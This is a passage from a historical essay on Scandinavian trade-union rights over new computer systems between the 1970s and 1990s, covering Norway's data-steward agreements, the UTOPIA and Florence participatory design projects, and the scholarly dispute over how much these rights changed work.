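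On paper, agreements on new technology covered many Norwegian workplaces. *Agreements on new technology 'still few'* (The Press, 1980), a New Zealand newspaper report, put the share at 90 per cent, a figure from a seminar in Christchurch at which Kristen Nygaard spoke. The figure is hard to reconcile with the large share of Norwegian workers outside any union, unless it counts every workplace with some union members or refers only to larger ones. It also does not measure how many workplaces used the rules. A framework agreement bound a member firm automatically, but the firm had a data steward only if its employees chose one, and the parties had to attempt a local agreement only if one of them asked.

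### Fixing what a system is for

The 1982 revision added the purpose clause. Under this clause, a firm that plans and begins to use a computer system should clearly define what the system will be used for, and may use it for other purposes only after discussions with the stewards.

The purpose clause deals with a problem that the rules on introducing systems miss. A firm may install a system for a purpose nobody minds and later find other uses for the stored data. Because the equipment is already there and a new use may need only another printed report, management might otherwise not think the change worth mentioning. Under the clause, management must take a new use back to the stewards even if the machine stays the same.

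Its strength depends on how the firm first defines the field. If a firm described a system's purpose as "stock control", it would have to go back to the stewards before measuring individual performance. If it wrote "stock control and operational follow-up", it might argue that it had already covered performance. Stewards therefore had good reason to press for a narrow definition at the start, when the employer still needed their cooperation.

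The clause also requires only discussion. The English edition of the 1982 agreement refers to ensuring employees "co-determination" in the development, introduction and use of systems. The corresponding passage of the 1978 Norwegian text uses *medinnflytelse* (joint influence), which fits the procedure better. A later version for aircraft technicians, NHO and Norsk Flytekniker Organisasjon's *Rammeavtale om teknologisk utvikling og datamaskinbaserte systemer*, keeps that word, the purpose clause, the data steward and the rule on outside experts. It adds that, before a firm makes its final choice of system, the parties should discuss how employees can help to develop or choose it.

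### An illustrative case: the stock system that counts people

This case is invented, but the rules are those of 1982. A wholesaler with 120 employees belongs to NAF, and its warehouse workers belong to an LO union. In 1982 the firm introduces a computer system to track stock. Workers type in a personal code whenever they take goods from a shelf, so that the office can trace mistakes. The firm and the stewards record the system's purpose as stock control. A year later the warehouse manager wants a weekly list of how many items each worker has picked.

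The data steward first demands that the firm hold off on the list until the two sides have discussed it, because measuring individual output is a different use from stock control. The figures are also personal data, since the code leads back to a named employee, so the firm needs an objective reason related to its business for using them. The list is a control measure too, and under a separate supplement to the Basic Agreement such measures must go no further than necessary and must treat employees equally. The steward can ask what problem the list would solve and whether shift totals would solve it equally well.

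Next the steward asks to see the documentation. It might show that the system records the time of each withdrawal but not the reason for a gap between withdrawals. A worker who spends twenty minutes waiting for a forklift truck, or helping a new colleague, would look slow. The steward can ask the firm's own programmer to confirm this. For an independent opinion, the union can ask for an outside expert through its confederation, but the manager may refuse.

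The steward can now raise the union's objections before the manager decides. Colleagues can add facts missing from the figures, such as that heavy goods take longer and that some workers always get the awkward aisles. If the manager goes ahead anyway, the steward is entitled to hear the reasons and to have minutes that both sides sign.

The firm must also draw up instructions on personal data in cooperation with the stewards. In its 1978 commentary, LO suggested that these instructions could specify which data to collect, how to store and use them, who may see them and who is responsible. The steward might propose that only the warehouse manager see individual figures, that the firm delete them after a month and that nobody use them in disciplinary cases. The steward can also ask for a local agreement with the same terms. If the manager refuses, the matter can go to LO and NAF.

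It is unclear whether the firm has to hold back the list while the confederations talk. The steward could argue that the firm may not use the data until the instructions exist, because the agreement makes them compulsory. The firm could answer that the rules on dismissals expressly require a delay and the rules on data do not. An employer confident of its reading would probably start the list and leave LO to decide whether to take the matter to the Labour Court.

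The union has a stronger position if the manager wants to use the figures to set piece rates. Separate guidelines on work studies require the firm to consult the stewards first and to train a work-study steward whom the employees elect. The standard time for a task must come from approved studies or recognised standard-time systems, and it must reflect what an experienced worker of average skill can do at a pace that doesn't harm their health. A weekly list of items picked is therefore unlikely to qualify. A firm cannot introduce piece rates based on standard-time systems without an agreement between the parties. For other piece rates, the confederations recommended provisionally applying the employer's proposal during a dispute and backdating the final result.

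The union has something close to co-determination in the strict sense over piece rates from standard-time systems, but not over the measuring. Once the manager has discussed the list, given an objective reason, consulted on the instructions and signed the minutes, the firm can start printing it. The workers may not strike over the list while their collective agreement is in force, and LO read that ban as covering even demands that a union had raised and lost in earlier bargaining. The Labour Court can decide whether the firm broke the rules, but not whether the list is a good idea.

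A local agreement may not last, either. Either side could usually end an open-ended agreement with a month's notice after local negotiations. If the agreement was tied to the term of the collective agreement, neither side could end it before the collective agreement expired, so that kind is safer for a steward who wants the limits on the list to survive a change of manager.

### Sweden: negotiate before deciding

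Sweden's Codetermination Act of 1976 requires an employer with a collective agreement to initiate negotiations with the union before deciding on a major change in its operations or its employees' working conditions. If the local talks fail, the union can take the matter to its national organisation. The employer must normally wait until the negotiations are over, but it can then carry out its plan without the union's consent, so despite its title the Act does not provide co-determination in the strict sense.

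The union can veto only some contracting out. Its national organisation can stop an employer from hiring an outside contractor if the arrangement would be likely to break a law or a collective agreement, or to go against accepted practice in the industry. The veto would not ordinarily apply when a firm buys a computer program for its own staff to use.

The Act led to agreements about technology. Deutsch describes a 1979 agreement in the postal service, made when new technology and reorganisation threatened 500 to 600 jobs at Stockholm's central post office, where about 4,700 women worked. Union and management agreed to preserve the level of employment, improve the content of the work and the working environment, and develop new services. Deutsch does not report how many of the threatened jobs survived. Employees in Swedish social insurance offices obtained a commitment that designers would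 consider their concerns from the start. One concern was the quality of service, so the workers were using their influence partly on behalf of clients, who were not part of the talks.

In 1982 the Swedish employers' confederation and the blue-collar and white-collar union federations signed an Agreement on Efficiency and Participation, which set detailed rules on technology. Unions would take part in planning any technical change that meant major changes for employees. The employer had to explain the reasons for the new technology and its foreseeable technical, economic, environmental and employment consequences. It also had to pay for training and keep employees on unchanged pay and conditions while they trained. The parties justified these rules largely by the need to keep Swedish companies competitive, and agreed that firms had to take the opportunities that technical modernisation offered.

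### Denmark: notify and listen

The Danish confederations regulated technology by agreement, as the Norwegians had. They made a technology agreement in the early 1980s and later incorporated it into their general Cooperation Agreement, which they renewed in 1986. Management and employee representatives discussed new technology in joint committees at the workplace. According to Kraft and Bansler, the employer had to tell employees about coming changes and hear their response, and could then introduce any technology that the law and existing collective agreements allowed. If the committee's discussions failed, either side could call for outside mediation.

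Kraft and Bansler wrote that a later Cooperation Agreement reaffirmed the employer's right to start and manage technological change, with virtually no restriction beyond having to notify the committees. They added that the committees suited the national unions, which preferred informal influence through close relations with employers' organisations. Local unions that openly challenged management put those relations at risk. This helps explain why Danish unions did not push harder for a right to delay, even while the DUE courses were training their stewards.

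The table shows what unions could do about an employer's plan for a new computer system under each country's main rules. It leaves out the power of Norwegian safety delegates to halt immediately dangerous work.

| | Norway, 1982 | Sweden, 1976 Act and 1982 agreement | Denmark, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Plans in plain language; all documentation for the data steward | Reasons for the system and its foreseeable consequences | Notice of coming changes |
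| Object | Before the decision, with reasons and signed minutes if overruled | In negotiations that the employer must open | In the joint committee |
| Delay | Only until management has heard the stewards | Normally until local and national negotiations end | Little formal power |
| Block | No | Only some contracting out | No |

Norway gave its data stewards the best access to information, including a specialist who could read the system's documentation, while Sweden gave its unions more time to negotiate. In the warehouse case, a Swedish union that regarded the weekly list as a major change in working conditions could insist on negotiating locally and then nationally before the manager started it. The delay might last only weeks, but a manager who wanted the figures soon would have a reason to offer a concession, such as deleting the names. A Norwegian data steward might know exactly why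 the figures were misleading but have nothing to offer in exchange for a better system.

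## 1981 to 1987: printers and nurses design their own systems

By the early 1980s a Scandinavian union could find out about a planned computer system, study it and put its objections to management. But a supplier had usually finished the system already, so objecting did little if every product on sale had the same problem. Suppose a newspaper has to choose among three packages for making up its pages, and all three let an editor place text and pictures by typing codes, leaving no work for the printer who used to design the page. The printers' union can object, and management may agree, but the paper still has to buy one of them or do without.

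The Swedish LO took this view in a 1981 report by its computer council, summarised in Martin's *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden*. A few manufacturers, above all IBM, dominated the development of computers. Their most important customers included governments engaged in the arms race and multinational firms that also operated in countries with weak labour movements. The Codetermination Act did little to help, since it gave unions no influence over a system that one subsidiary of a large group developed for use in another.

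Researchers from the union projects of the 1970s had run into the same limit in individual workplaces. In their 1980 programme for a new project, they wrote that existing production technology was more and more often an "insurmountable barrier" to what unions wanted from work (quoted in Lundin, *Designing Democracy*, 2011). The project's prospectus, according to Martin, added that firms increasingly bought complete packages, with training that taught people to run the equipment but not to change it or understand the whole process. Only resisting such packages was a "defensive strategy", which would fail as production came to depend less on trade skills. Under an "offensive strategy", the unions would draw up the technology and the training themselves.

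No union could afford to develop printing machinery. Software cost much less, and a union could keep adapting it at each workplace, so the researchers called software a foot in the door.

Lundin points out that the researchers behind this plan had given up the older belief that technical change follows one inevitable path, but still assumed that technology largely shapes working conditions. If they were right, a union that designed the machine would also be designing much of the job.

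### The newspaper printers

The new project was UTOPIA, a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, a federation of Nordic printing unions, started it with the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a state-funded research institute. Computer scientists from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University in Denmark joined them. The main work ran from 1981 to the end of 1984. Some accounts date its end to 1985 or 1986, probably because the team kept publicizing its results.

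The printers had good reason to take part. Before computers, according to Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface*, an assistant editor sketched each newspaper page, and graphic workers then worked out exactly where the text and pictures would go on the printing plate. The new equipment let assistant editors position everything themselves. In Sweden, the graphic workers' union had signed a technology agreement with the employers in 1974, two years before the Codetermination Act. It included some job guarantees, rights to retraining and rules on who would staff new equipment. But a printer with a guaranteed job could still end up doing work that didn't use their skills.

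About fifteen people worked on UTOPIA. Five were graphic workers, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, and the rest were mostly computer scientists and social scientists. A reference group from the graphic unions of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden followed the work. The project focused on page make-up and image processing for newspapers.

### From diagrams to cardboard

The researchers began as systems designers normally did, by interviewing the graphic workers and drawing diagrams of how information flowed in the existing work and would flow in a future system. The graphic workers found the diagrams too abstract to discuss, which made it hard for the researchers to learn what skilled printers wanted from a computer.

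They then changed several things. Researchers and printers spent much more time teaching each other their trades, and together they visited newspapers, trade fairs, equipment suppliers and research laboratories. From 1982 they also worked with mock-ups, which are rough models of equipment that does not yet exist. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, in *Co-operative Design*, list what the project's laboratory in Stockholm contained:

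- wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus
- colour slides of screen images, which the team also pasted on the walls in sequence to show the steps of a job
- a graphic workstation, on which the researchers could show prototypes of the software
- a box of waxed cards for trying out different ways of organising the work

The printers laid out pages on this equipment as if it worked, and they could point out awkward steps and missing functions.

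The cardboard laser printer is the best-known example. It was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. Ehn (1992), in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, explains that in 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The designers knew that a cheap one would soon be possible. The box reminded the typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type to check a page before printing it. They could then see that the new technology might bring the proof machine back in a better form, and work out where it would stand and who would use it.

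Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the advantage of this "design-by-doing" is that workers can show their skill by using it, so they don't need to put their work into words. Ehn explains it with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that what a picture describes depends on how people use it. A data-flow diagram meant something to the designers because they had learned to build systems from such diagrams. The typographers saw no connection between the diagram and making up a page, but they did see one in a cardboard box standing where the proof machine used to stand.

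The evidence for mock-ups comes from the people who invented the method. They introduced it at the same time as the visits and the longer periods of mutual teaching, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It is still plausible that mock-ups helped, and this matters for any attempt to find out what workers value. In the metalworkers' project, members had already been unable to state goals for systems they had barely discussed. An interviewer who asked a typographer in 1982 about desktop laser printers would have got no useful answer, but the same typographer could have said a good deal after an hour with the mock-up. Mock-ups also cost little, which is one reason designers later used them in projects with no union behind them.

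The cards could show a printer and an editor sharing a task, but no newspaper managers took part in the laboratory work, and the reference group came entirely from the graphic unions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig suspect that working in a laboratory weakened the project's influence on real workplaces.

### The computer as a craftsman's tool

From this work the researchers developed what they called the tool perspective. *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers* contrasts it with the usual systems perspective, in which people, machines and materials look alike and work is reduced to procedures, some of which a computer can take over. Designers who take the tool perspective start from the work itself and aim to build tools that skilled workers use while they control production. The model was traditional crafts, where a tool such as a carpenter's plane makes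 good work possible only for someone who knows how to use it.

Martin explains how the project turned this into technical requirements. The team first asked what skilled page-makers know, which is largely what makes a page readable. Journalists choose the content, write the text and distribute it among the pages, and the page-maker gives the result its typographical form. The team then worked out what the equipment had to do for page-makers to use that knowledge, and finally which technical characteristics this required. To fix a headline that crowds a photograph, for example, a page-maker has to be able to see both together at a legible size, move one of them and judge the result at once. A system that accepts typed codes and shows the page only when it is finished does not allow this, even if it produces pages faster.

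ISA-KLAR at Örebro had used the repair workers' knowledge to instruct them, while UTOPIA collected the printers' knowledge so that a computer could follow the printers' instructions. Studying how people do their jobs can therefore serve opposite purposes, depending on who decides how to use the findings.

The graphic unions thought training for such tools should cover more than how to operate them. Andersen draws on a UTOPIA report by the computer scientist Merete Bartholdy about retraining at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende*. The union insisted on courses both for the 200 workers who stayed after the new equipment arrived and for the 200 whom the paper had dismissed. The courses covered the typesetting system, some programming and the effects of computers on society. Bartholdy concluded that workers need to understand what a program is and how it models their work, but don't need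 to master the tedious syntax of a programming language. That seems a sensible standard for anyone who has to negotiate about software.

### A vendor and a sponsor

UTOPIA could specify a system but not manufacture one. Liber, a large state-owned Swedish publishing company, already planned to sell newspaper production equipment and had set up a development project called TIPS, the Text and Image Processing System. Before selling abroad, Liber wanted to establish itself in the Nordic market, where equipment that the printing unions accepted would be easier to sell.

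Under an agreement between the two projects, which Martin reports, UTOPIA would keep developing, testing and revising its requirements, suggest ways of meeting them, and prepare training for the new system. TIPS would try out technical solutions and evaluate the system against the requirements. It could choose whatever solutions suited its budget and timetable, and UTOPIA did not have to endorse the result. The printers had gained consultation with a developer, which neither the Basic Agreement nor the Codetermination Act gave them because both dealt only with employers. The developer still made the final decisions.

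Funding was harder to arrange. The graphic unions and the Centre for Working Life could pay for planning but not for the development work. The Swedish government's board for technical development rejected repeated applications to its computer section, partly because the project had no commercial partner. Martin thinks staff who were used to dealing with companies and technical universities could not take a union's research project seriously and almost went out of their way to find grounds for refusal. After Liber joined and LO applied pressure, the board's procurement section approved the project. But because the board had classified UTOPIA as procurement, it would not fund further work with TIPS once the system reached its first pilot installation in a newsroom at the end of 1984.

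Lundin doubts that the project could have existed without state agencies and sympathetic companies. Besides Liber, its partners included *Aftonbladet*, a Social Democratic daily in Stockholm, and *Information*, a staff-owned Danish newspaper. The project struggled to find money even under these unusually friendly conditions.

In 1983 the team published its requirement specifications and gave them to Liber as a basis for TIPS. Local unions also used them in negotiations to decide what to demand of any new system or work organisation, which they could do whether or not Liber succeeded. The team also explained its results in a final issue of the project newsletter. According to Göransdotter (2024), it had a print run of 45,000 copies and gave advice on setting requirements for new tools and negotiating over them.

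### What happened to TIPS at *Aftonbladet*

The first pilot installation was at *Aftonbladet*. Under the agreement with Liber, UTOPIA members were to help install the system, define how people would work with it and recommend training. Kraft and Bansler report that the newspaper's management refused to cooperate or adopt the new work organisation, and that the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. *Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but the team had to give up the work organisation it had planned.

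Later accounts seem to conflict about what happened to the system. Kraft and Bansler write that the newspaper bought it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that several newspapers tested it but that it was "never taken into use", because the vendor ran short of capital. Bødker and colleagues, all former project members, mention a pilot tool "built and used at Aftonbladet".

The project members' own accounts mostly resolve this. Bødker and colleagues describe a pilot installation of the image system, one part of TIPS, in real production at *Aftonbladet*. Ehn adds that several newspapers tried TIPS, but Liber ran out of money before it could finish a product for the market and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. So *Aftonbladet* did buy and use a pilot version of the part that handled pictures. The finished system for making up whole pages, which mattered most to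 the printers, never reached the market, and "never taken into use" is true of that system. It is unclear how long the pilot remained in service.

Explanations for the failure also differ. Ehn blames the limited money and technical capacity of small countries and thinks the model itself was sound. Lundin, following the researchers' later statements, says that a lack of cooperation between unions ended their hope of a new Scandinavian model of technological development. Lack of capital explains why there was no product, but not why *Aftonbladet*, which had the equipment, did not reorganise the work. The refusal of management and the journalists' union explains that better.

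Ehn's defence of the model is therefore too generous. UTOPIA had an agreement with Liber, the company that made the system, but Liber could not commit *Aftonbladet* to a way of working. In the terms now used for AI, the printers had won some influence over the developer but no comparable influence over the deployer. The newspaper also took the technology without the work organisation that went with it, which counts against the assumption that Lundin identifies.

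A pilot at one newspaper cannot show how other managers would have reacted. Bødker and colleagues, who worked on the project, later wrote that unions came to understand the technology better and helped to change laws and agreements, but that the work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'". They consider the design methods, and the printers' knowledge of what to demand, more important than the pilot system.

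Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA's requirement specifications may have helped, but the 1974 job guarantees probably did more because they were binding and came seven years earlier.

### Florence: a system for nurses

The Florence project, which ran from 1984 to 1987, began from a similar worry that the large computer manufacturers would have too much influence on workplaces. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked on it, chose nursing because nurses work closely with other professions, are mostly women, and mostly do work other than industrial production. The earlier union projects had dealt mainly with production work and with men.

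The researchers had set out their principles in advance as the "application perspective". They held that designers must understand a computer system in the setting where people use it, and should base it on what staff need to know to keep the daily work going. They also held that people come before the system, and that the measure of success is the benefit to users, whatever the organisation as a whole gains. The last principle is the most demanding, since a hospital would normally justify a purchase by what it saves.

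The aim of Florence was to build systems around the nurses' professional language and skills, and to test them in real work. The project involved at least two hospital wards, to avoid designing for the habits of one place. Nurses and designers taught each other their fields, as the printers and researchers had done in UTOPIA. The project produced two prototypes and then a pilot system, which the hospital kept using after the project formally ended.

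That is a better practical result than TIPS achieved. One likely reason is that the team developed the system in the wards where nurses would use it, so questions about how it fitted the work came up during design. In UTOPIA they came up only after the printers had finished the specification. But continued use is weak evidence of quality, because a ward may keep a system out of habit. Bjerknes and Bratteteig are also assessing their own work.

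The Florence researchers concluded that designers can build a computer system for a profession even though its members work in differently organised places. They also concluded that the usefulness of any particular application depends heavily on how a workplace is organised and even on its physical layout, so designers have to tailor it to each workplace. This makes an alternative to the manufacturers' products expensive, because a manufacturer can sell the same program to a hundred hospitals, while a system on the Florence model needs someone to adapt it ward by ward.

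The pilot was also not connected to the hospital's other computer systems, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig admit that it would have been more useful if it had been. If a nurse planned the day on the ward's own system while test results arrived on another, for example, the nurse would have to copy information between the two, and the doctor who ordered a test might never see the plan. A system designed for one group's daily work is likely to suit that group, but it can leave out the places where the group depends on others.

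### One occupation at the expense of others

Bjerknes and Bratteteig make the more serious charge that UTOPIA supported graphic workers "at the expense of women and unskilled men". They see it as continuing the history of the guilds and printing unions, which protected their members' jobs by controlling who could learn the trade and use its tools.

The perforator typists were women who typed into computers what journalists had written on typewriters. The new systems threatened their job by making it easy for journalists to type straight into the computer. In 1983 Gunnarson and Lodin discussed how the typists could benefit from the change by taking over some of the graphic workers' traditional tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it difficult to see any effect of this idea in the agreements on work organisation that UTOPIA approved.

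A detail in Andersen supports them. One of the project's reports, by Angelika Dilschmann and Ehn, describes editorial layout as a natural part of the assistant editor's job, and the careful calculation and execution of the editor's sketch as graphic work. Computers blurred the line between the two kinds of work, and a collective agreement sent disputes about it to a special committee of graphic workers and journalists. The typists, whose work lay between that of the two groups, had no seats of their own.

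The tool perspective adds to the difficulty. Göransdotter reports that the union feared employers wanted layout tools that almost anyone could use, which would lower the value of the printers' skills and their pay. UTOPIA responded by designing tools for experts, and in her judgement this in effect kept less skilled workers out of the trade. Tools that only a trained typographer could use well protected typographers from deskilling, but they also made it harder for women working as typists to enter the trade.

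In UTOPIA's defence, the project did not create the threat to the typists, which came from journalists using keyboards and would have existed with any vendor's system. *Aftonbladet* also never adopted UTOPIA's work organisation, and the pilot there handled pictures, so it is unlikely to have eliminated any typist's job. Ehn comes closest to a direct reply when he writes that the project showed newspapers have technical and organisational alternatives that harm no professional group and still keep quality high and efficiency reasonable. He concedes that the lack of cooperation between unions might do more to defeat these alternatives than owners or vendors would.

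Ehn's reply shows that a fair arrangement was possible, but not that UTOPIA pursued one for the typists. The charge is partly right. Nobody has shown that the project took work away from the women, but it gave them no say in a design that affected them, and the agreements do not seem to have included the obvious remedy of training them in layout. By Bjerknes and Bratteteig's standard that every group has a right to put forward its interests, this was a democratic failure even if no one lost a job because of it.

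Bjerknes and Bratteteig apply the same criticism to their own project. The Florence project group included doctors and nursing assistants as well as nurses, because designing for nurses alone proved impossible on a ward. Yet the application perspective still took one party's side and assumed that the staff agreed with each other, so the project overlooked conflicts between them. The additional representatives brought more knowledge about the work, but the group still had no way to decide whose tasks a system should protect when two occupations wanted the same ones.

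Ehn later concluded, among other things, that a local union's strategy has to rest on solidarity among all the groups of workers involved, across trade and union boundaries. At a newspaper, that would have meant making the journalists' union and the typists partners before the printers decided what the system should do.

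## 1986 to 2018: the dispute over what the rights changed

By the mid-1980s, unions in all three countries had rights to information about new computer systems, a method for studying them, and a few examples of what a better system might look like. It was harder to tell whether ordinary workplaces had changed, because the best-known accounts came from people who had run the projects. From 1986, Danish researchers published less hopeful findings. Philip Kraft, an American sociologist, and Jørgen Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, presented these at a US conference in 1992 and concluded that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted the collective resource approach.

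### Why a right to be heard might change little

After visits by Nygaard, Ehn and others around 1980, many Americans hoped that unions might gain through technology what decades of bargaining and legislation had not delivered. Kraft and Bansler were responding to this hope. The reasoning behind it was that Scandinavian employers had to keep improving their technology to compete abroad and needed their workers' cooperation to do it, so a union that supplied the innovations itself could ask for more control over the work in return.

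Kraft and Bansler thought attitudes were an obstacle. Scandinavian unions had pursued cooperation with employers since the end of the nineteenth century, and most officials, stewards and members supported the policy. In workplaces where people trusted their managers, stewards were often reluctant to join an investigation that assumed a conflict of interests between workers and managers.

Kraft and Bansler also blamed consultation itself. The joint committees could discuss objections but could not stop the employer. In Kraft and Bansler's view, this diffused workers' doubts and steered them into channels where they did little harm to the employer's plans. The national confederations had helped build the system, so a local union that campaigned over technology threatened them as well as the employer. Kraft and Bansler expected the collective resource approach to have little success unless it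 changed the whole system of industrial relations.

In their conclusion they go further and claim that the system "precludes effective worker initiatives at the level of production". That is too strong, because the repair workers at Örebro got management to halt ISA-KLAR and then designed their own way of planning the work, within the same kind of system. But they needed outside researchers, an investigation group of 14 people and more than a year. Kraft and Bansler's figures on Danish industry suggest that few workplaces could have done the same. Of 6,932 manufacturing firms in 1985, half had fewer than 20 employees and 5 per cent had 200 or more. In a firm of 20, a group the size of Örebro's would have taken most of the staff. The approach could therefore have stayed rare even if every national union had liked it.

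### The Danish studies

Kraft and Bansler relied on three Danish studies. The earliest, by Clausen and Lorentzen (1986), followed the introduction of new technology in four cases. The local unions were mostly unprepared to influence it and often tried to stop it or slow it down. They concentrated almost entirely on the number of jobs, which they had very little power to affect, and many felt resigned and powerless as a result.

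In a doctoral thesis, Stranddorf (1989) reviewed the Scandinavian literature and conducted case studies. Stranddorf found that attempts to use the collective resource approach had been largely unsuccessful so far. Managers planned with knowledge and money that they already had and workers lacked. Employees found it hard to start their own activities because of internal conflicts, lack of interest and the difficulty of building up knowledge. Stranddorf thought that big experimental projects helped to develop the strategy but took too many resources to be a way of spreading it, and that the approach would have to become a basic perspective in everyday union work.

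Clausen and Jensen (1990) compared different ways of assessing technology and listed seven problems with this one:

- Local unions seldom have enough knowledge and time.
- Work on technology fits badly with a union's usual activities, and officials give it low priority.
- One or two enthusiasts within a union often promote the approach, with little effect in the long run.
- Much of the union movement fears that working with these researchers will undermine its policy of cooperating with employers.
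- At the level of the firm, it is hard to find clear "decision points" at which to put demands to management.
- Employees come in too late, after management has made the important decisions.
- Many unions care more about recruiting members from other unions, when new technology arrives, than about how the firm will use it.

Both timing problems affect the legal rights, because the Norwegian rule of 1982 and the Swedish Act assume that a decision happens at a particular moment. A firm may instead choose a consultant in March, accept the consultant's preferred supplier in May and sign a contract in September, treating each step as a technical detail. By September little remains to discuss, although nobody has clearly broken the rule. A union with a standing right to all the documentation, as in Norway, would be more likely to notice the step in March, if somebody had time to read the papers.

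Better rights could also help with the lack of knowledge and time, for instance by requiring employers to pay for training and experts. But they would do little about the four problems within the unions. The clearest of these is rivalry over members, which is similar to the typists' position in UTOPIA.

The three studies agree, which gives them some weight, and the obstacles Clausen and Jensen describe are specific enough for a union to check against its own experience. But the studies are weak evidence of how much difference the rights made. Kraft and Bansler do not explain how Clausen and Lorentzen chose their four cases or how many case studies Stranddorf made, and none of the findings they report comes from comparing workplaces that used the rights with similar ones that did not. The cases also come largely from Denmark, where unions had the least formal power of the three countries,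 so it would be risky to apply the results to Norway or Sweden. The Danish results do show that rights to notice and a hearing were not enough to make unions active, even in a country where nearly all private-sector workers belonged to one.

### Did the national unions turn against the strategy?

In 1992 Kraft and Bansler also claimed that the union and employer confederations had funded the early projects together with governments, and had cut the money once they saw that it was financing a challenge to their own system. In *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (Bansler and Kraft, 1994), they withdrew the claim about who had paid, since the money had come from the Scandinavian governments.

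In its place they published extracts from Bansler's 1985 interviews with three of the researchers. Morten Kyng recalled that the Danish Technology Council, a state body, did not want to fund DUE because the project would work with unions. Officials of the Danish LO then told the council unofficially that its membership would change if it refused. Nygaard remembered less trouble in Norway, but the research council there had also heard that many members of parliament would want an explanation if it rejected the metalworkers' project. Ehn said that the Swedish LO was lukewarm about UTOPIA because by the end of DEMOS it had changed its policy and begun to criticise the researchers.

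These recollections come from people who had wanted the money, but they are fairly consistent with each other. In the 1970s the Danish LO used its political connections to get a union project started, which does not fit well with a general distrust of the approach. The Swedish LO had become less enthusiastic by about 1980, though it still pressed the government's technology board on UTOPIA's behalf. The claim that national unions distrusted the strategy therefore seems true of some unions at some times. That distrust helps explain why the projects depended so much on friendly governments, whose support could end with an election.

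### Kyng's reply and Suchman's comment

Kyng answered in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). According to Bansler and Kraft, he treated their assessment as opinion without evidence. He also insisted that the researchers had always understood the limits of their strategy, and quoted a 1987 passage in which he and Ehn admitted that a local union cannot really compete with management's resources. Bansler and Kraft replied that their assessment rested largely on the Danish studies and on a long research project of their own. They called the 1987 passage a ritual disclaimer, because the sentence before it describes the strategy as "workable and most useful". They accepted that the researchers were cautious by 1987 but thought they had been much less so in 1980, when they were touring the United States.

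This part of the exchange is about who had promised what, and it settles little. Kyng's *Users and computers* gives a more substantial answer by comparing the unions' position before and after the projects. Around 1970 they had left technology to management. By 1995 they had two decades of experience in treating it as a possible source of conflict and handled it much like health, safety and wages. They also had the technology agreements and the courses for stewards. The graphic workers' unions had decided to print 70,000 copies of UTOPIA's final report. Kyng adds that the Nordic employers' association considered UTOPIA such a success for the unions that it decided to imitate the project, to make its own members less dependent on vendors.

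Most of these facts are about what unions knew and could do, while Kraft and Bansler asked what happened at work, so both sides could be right. For example, a steward who had taken the one-week course might have negotiated a better shift system at one warehouse, and a researcher studying four other workplaces would not have found out. Settling the dispute would have required comparing many workplaces that had trained stewards with similar ones that didn't, and neither side cited such a study.

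Kyng also conceded that the strategy of offering alternative systems, as in UTOPIA, "basically failed in the implementation phase" because the national conditions it needed never came about. The combination of resources under workers' control, independent investigations and negotiation with management had almost disappeared from participatory design. The main exception Kyng could name was in Australia, where a public-sector union and the national tax office had set up a research centre to support staff through ten years of changes to computer systems and work organisation.

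They remained furthest apart on whether cooperation between designers and users is itself a form of workplace democracy. In *Design at Work* (1991), a collection that spread the Scandinavian methods in the United States, Greenbaum and Kyng admitted that questions of democracy had been "swept to the side" while the contributors worked on cooperation, which they called a first step towards it. Bansler and Kraft did not believe that democracy would follow. They argued that giving some workers a better choice of tools does not settle how fast people must work, whether there will be any work, or who will get it. They feared that the benefits would go to employees who were already relatively privileged, and cited later work by Clausen and Lorentzen, who distinguished "rationalisation winners", with the most interesting jobs, from losers with boring work and unattractive hours.

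Kyng replied that the forces that matter most lie outside computer science. He argued that where general conditions favour users, an ordinary development project gives them more leverage if it adopts the new techniques. This is reasonable, but it depends on those conditions, and Kraft and Bansler had complained that they were missing.

In *Strengthening Our Collective Resources* (1998), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, commented on Kyng's work. Gregory's *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design* (2003) quotes her central argument. Suchman held that designing computer systems is inherently based on values and tied up with long-standing political struggles. The Scandinavian approach treated systems development as a place to pursue industrial democracy, rather than regarding these values and struggles as a flaw in what ought to be neutral work.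 Suchman also repeated Kyng's remark about the disappearance of worker-controlled resources, so she was not simply defending the record.

Suchman and the critics were judging different things. Suchman credits the Scandinavians with saying which values they were pursuing, as designers should if every design favours some values over others. Kraft and Bansler could agree and still ask how many workers had ended up with a system that reflected the workers' own values.

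### From politics to the designer's conscience

Bjerknes and Bratteteig, looking back on a tradition they belonged to, noticed that the projects had changed where they sought democracy. They sort the projects by whether they deal with the organisation as a whole or side with a particular group, and by whether they try to change institutions, such as laws and agreements, or concentrate on how people behave in a particular setting.

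The cooperation projects of the 1960s aimed at institutions and whole organisations. The union projects of the 1970s and UTOPIA still aimed at institutions, but on behalf of one group. Florence and the cooperative design work that followed UTOPIA kept the focus on particular groups and turned to techniques for single projects. By then, the question had become how an individual system developer should act to give users influence. Bjerknes and Bratteteig call this a move from politics to ethics and link it to the effort to make systems development a profession with a code of conduct.

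Bjerknes and Bratteteig object mainly that this asks too much of one person. Suppose a designer builds a prototype of a scheduling system with a group of home-care workers and finds that they want to keep the time between visits, which the manager wants to abolish. A union could negotiate over this, but the designer can only argue with the manager who is paying for the work, and in 1994 had no professional organisation to turn to. Kaj Grønbæk, who helped to develop the prototyping methods, had already written that experimental design can uncover conflicts but cannot deal with them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that if the organisation does not want the changes that come out of the workshops, the process has been a nice experiment for those who took part. In their 1995 version of the argument, which Gregory quotes, they reject the belief that a democratic process will by itself produce a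 democratic result.

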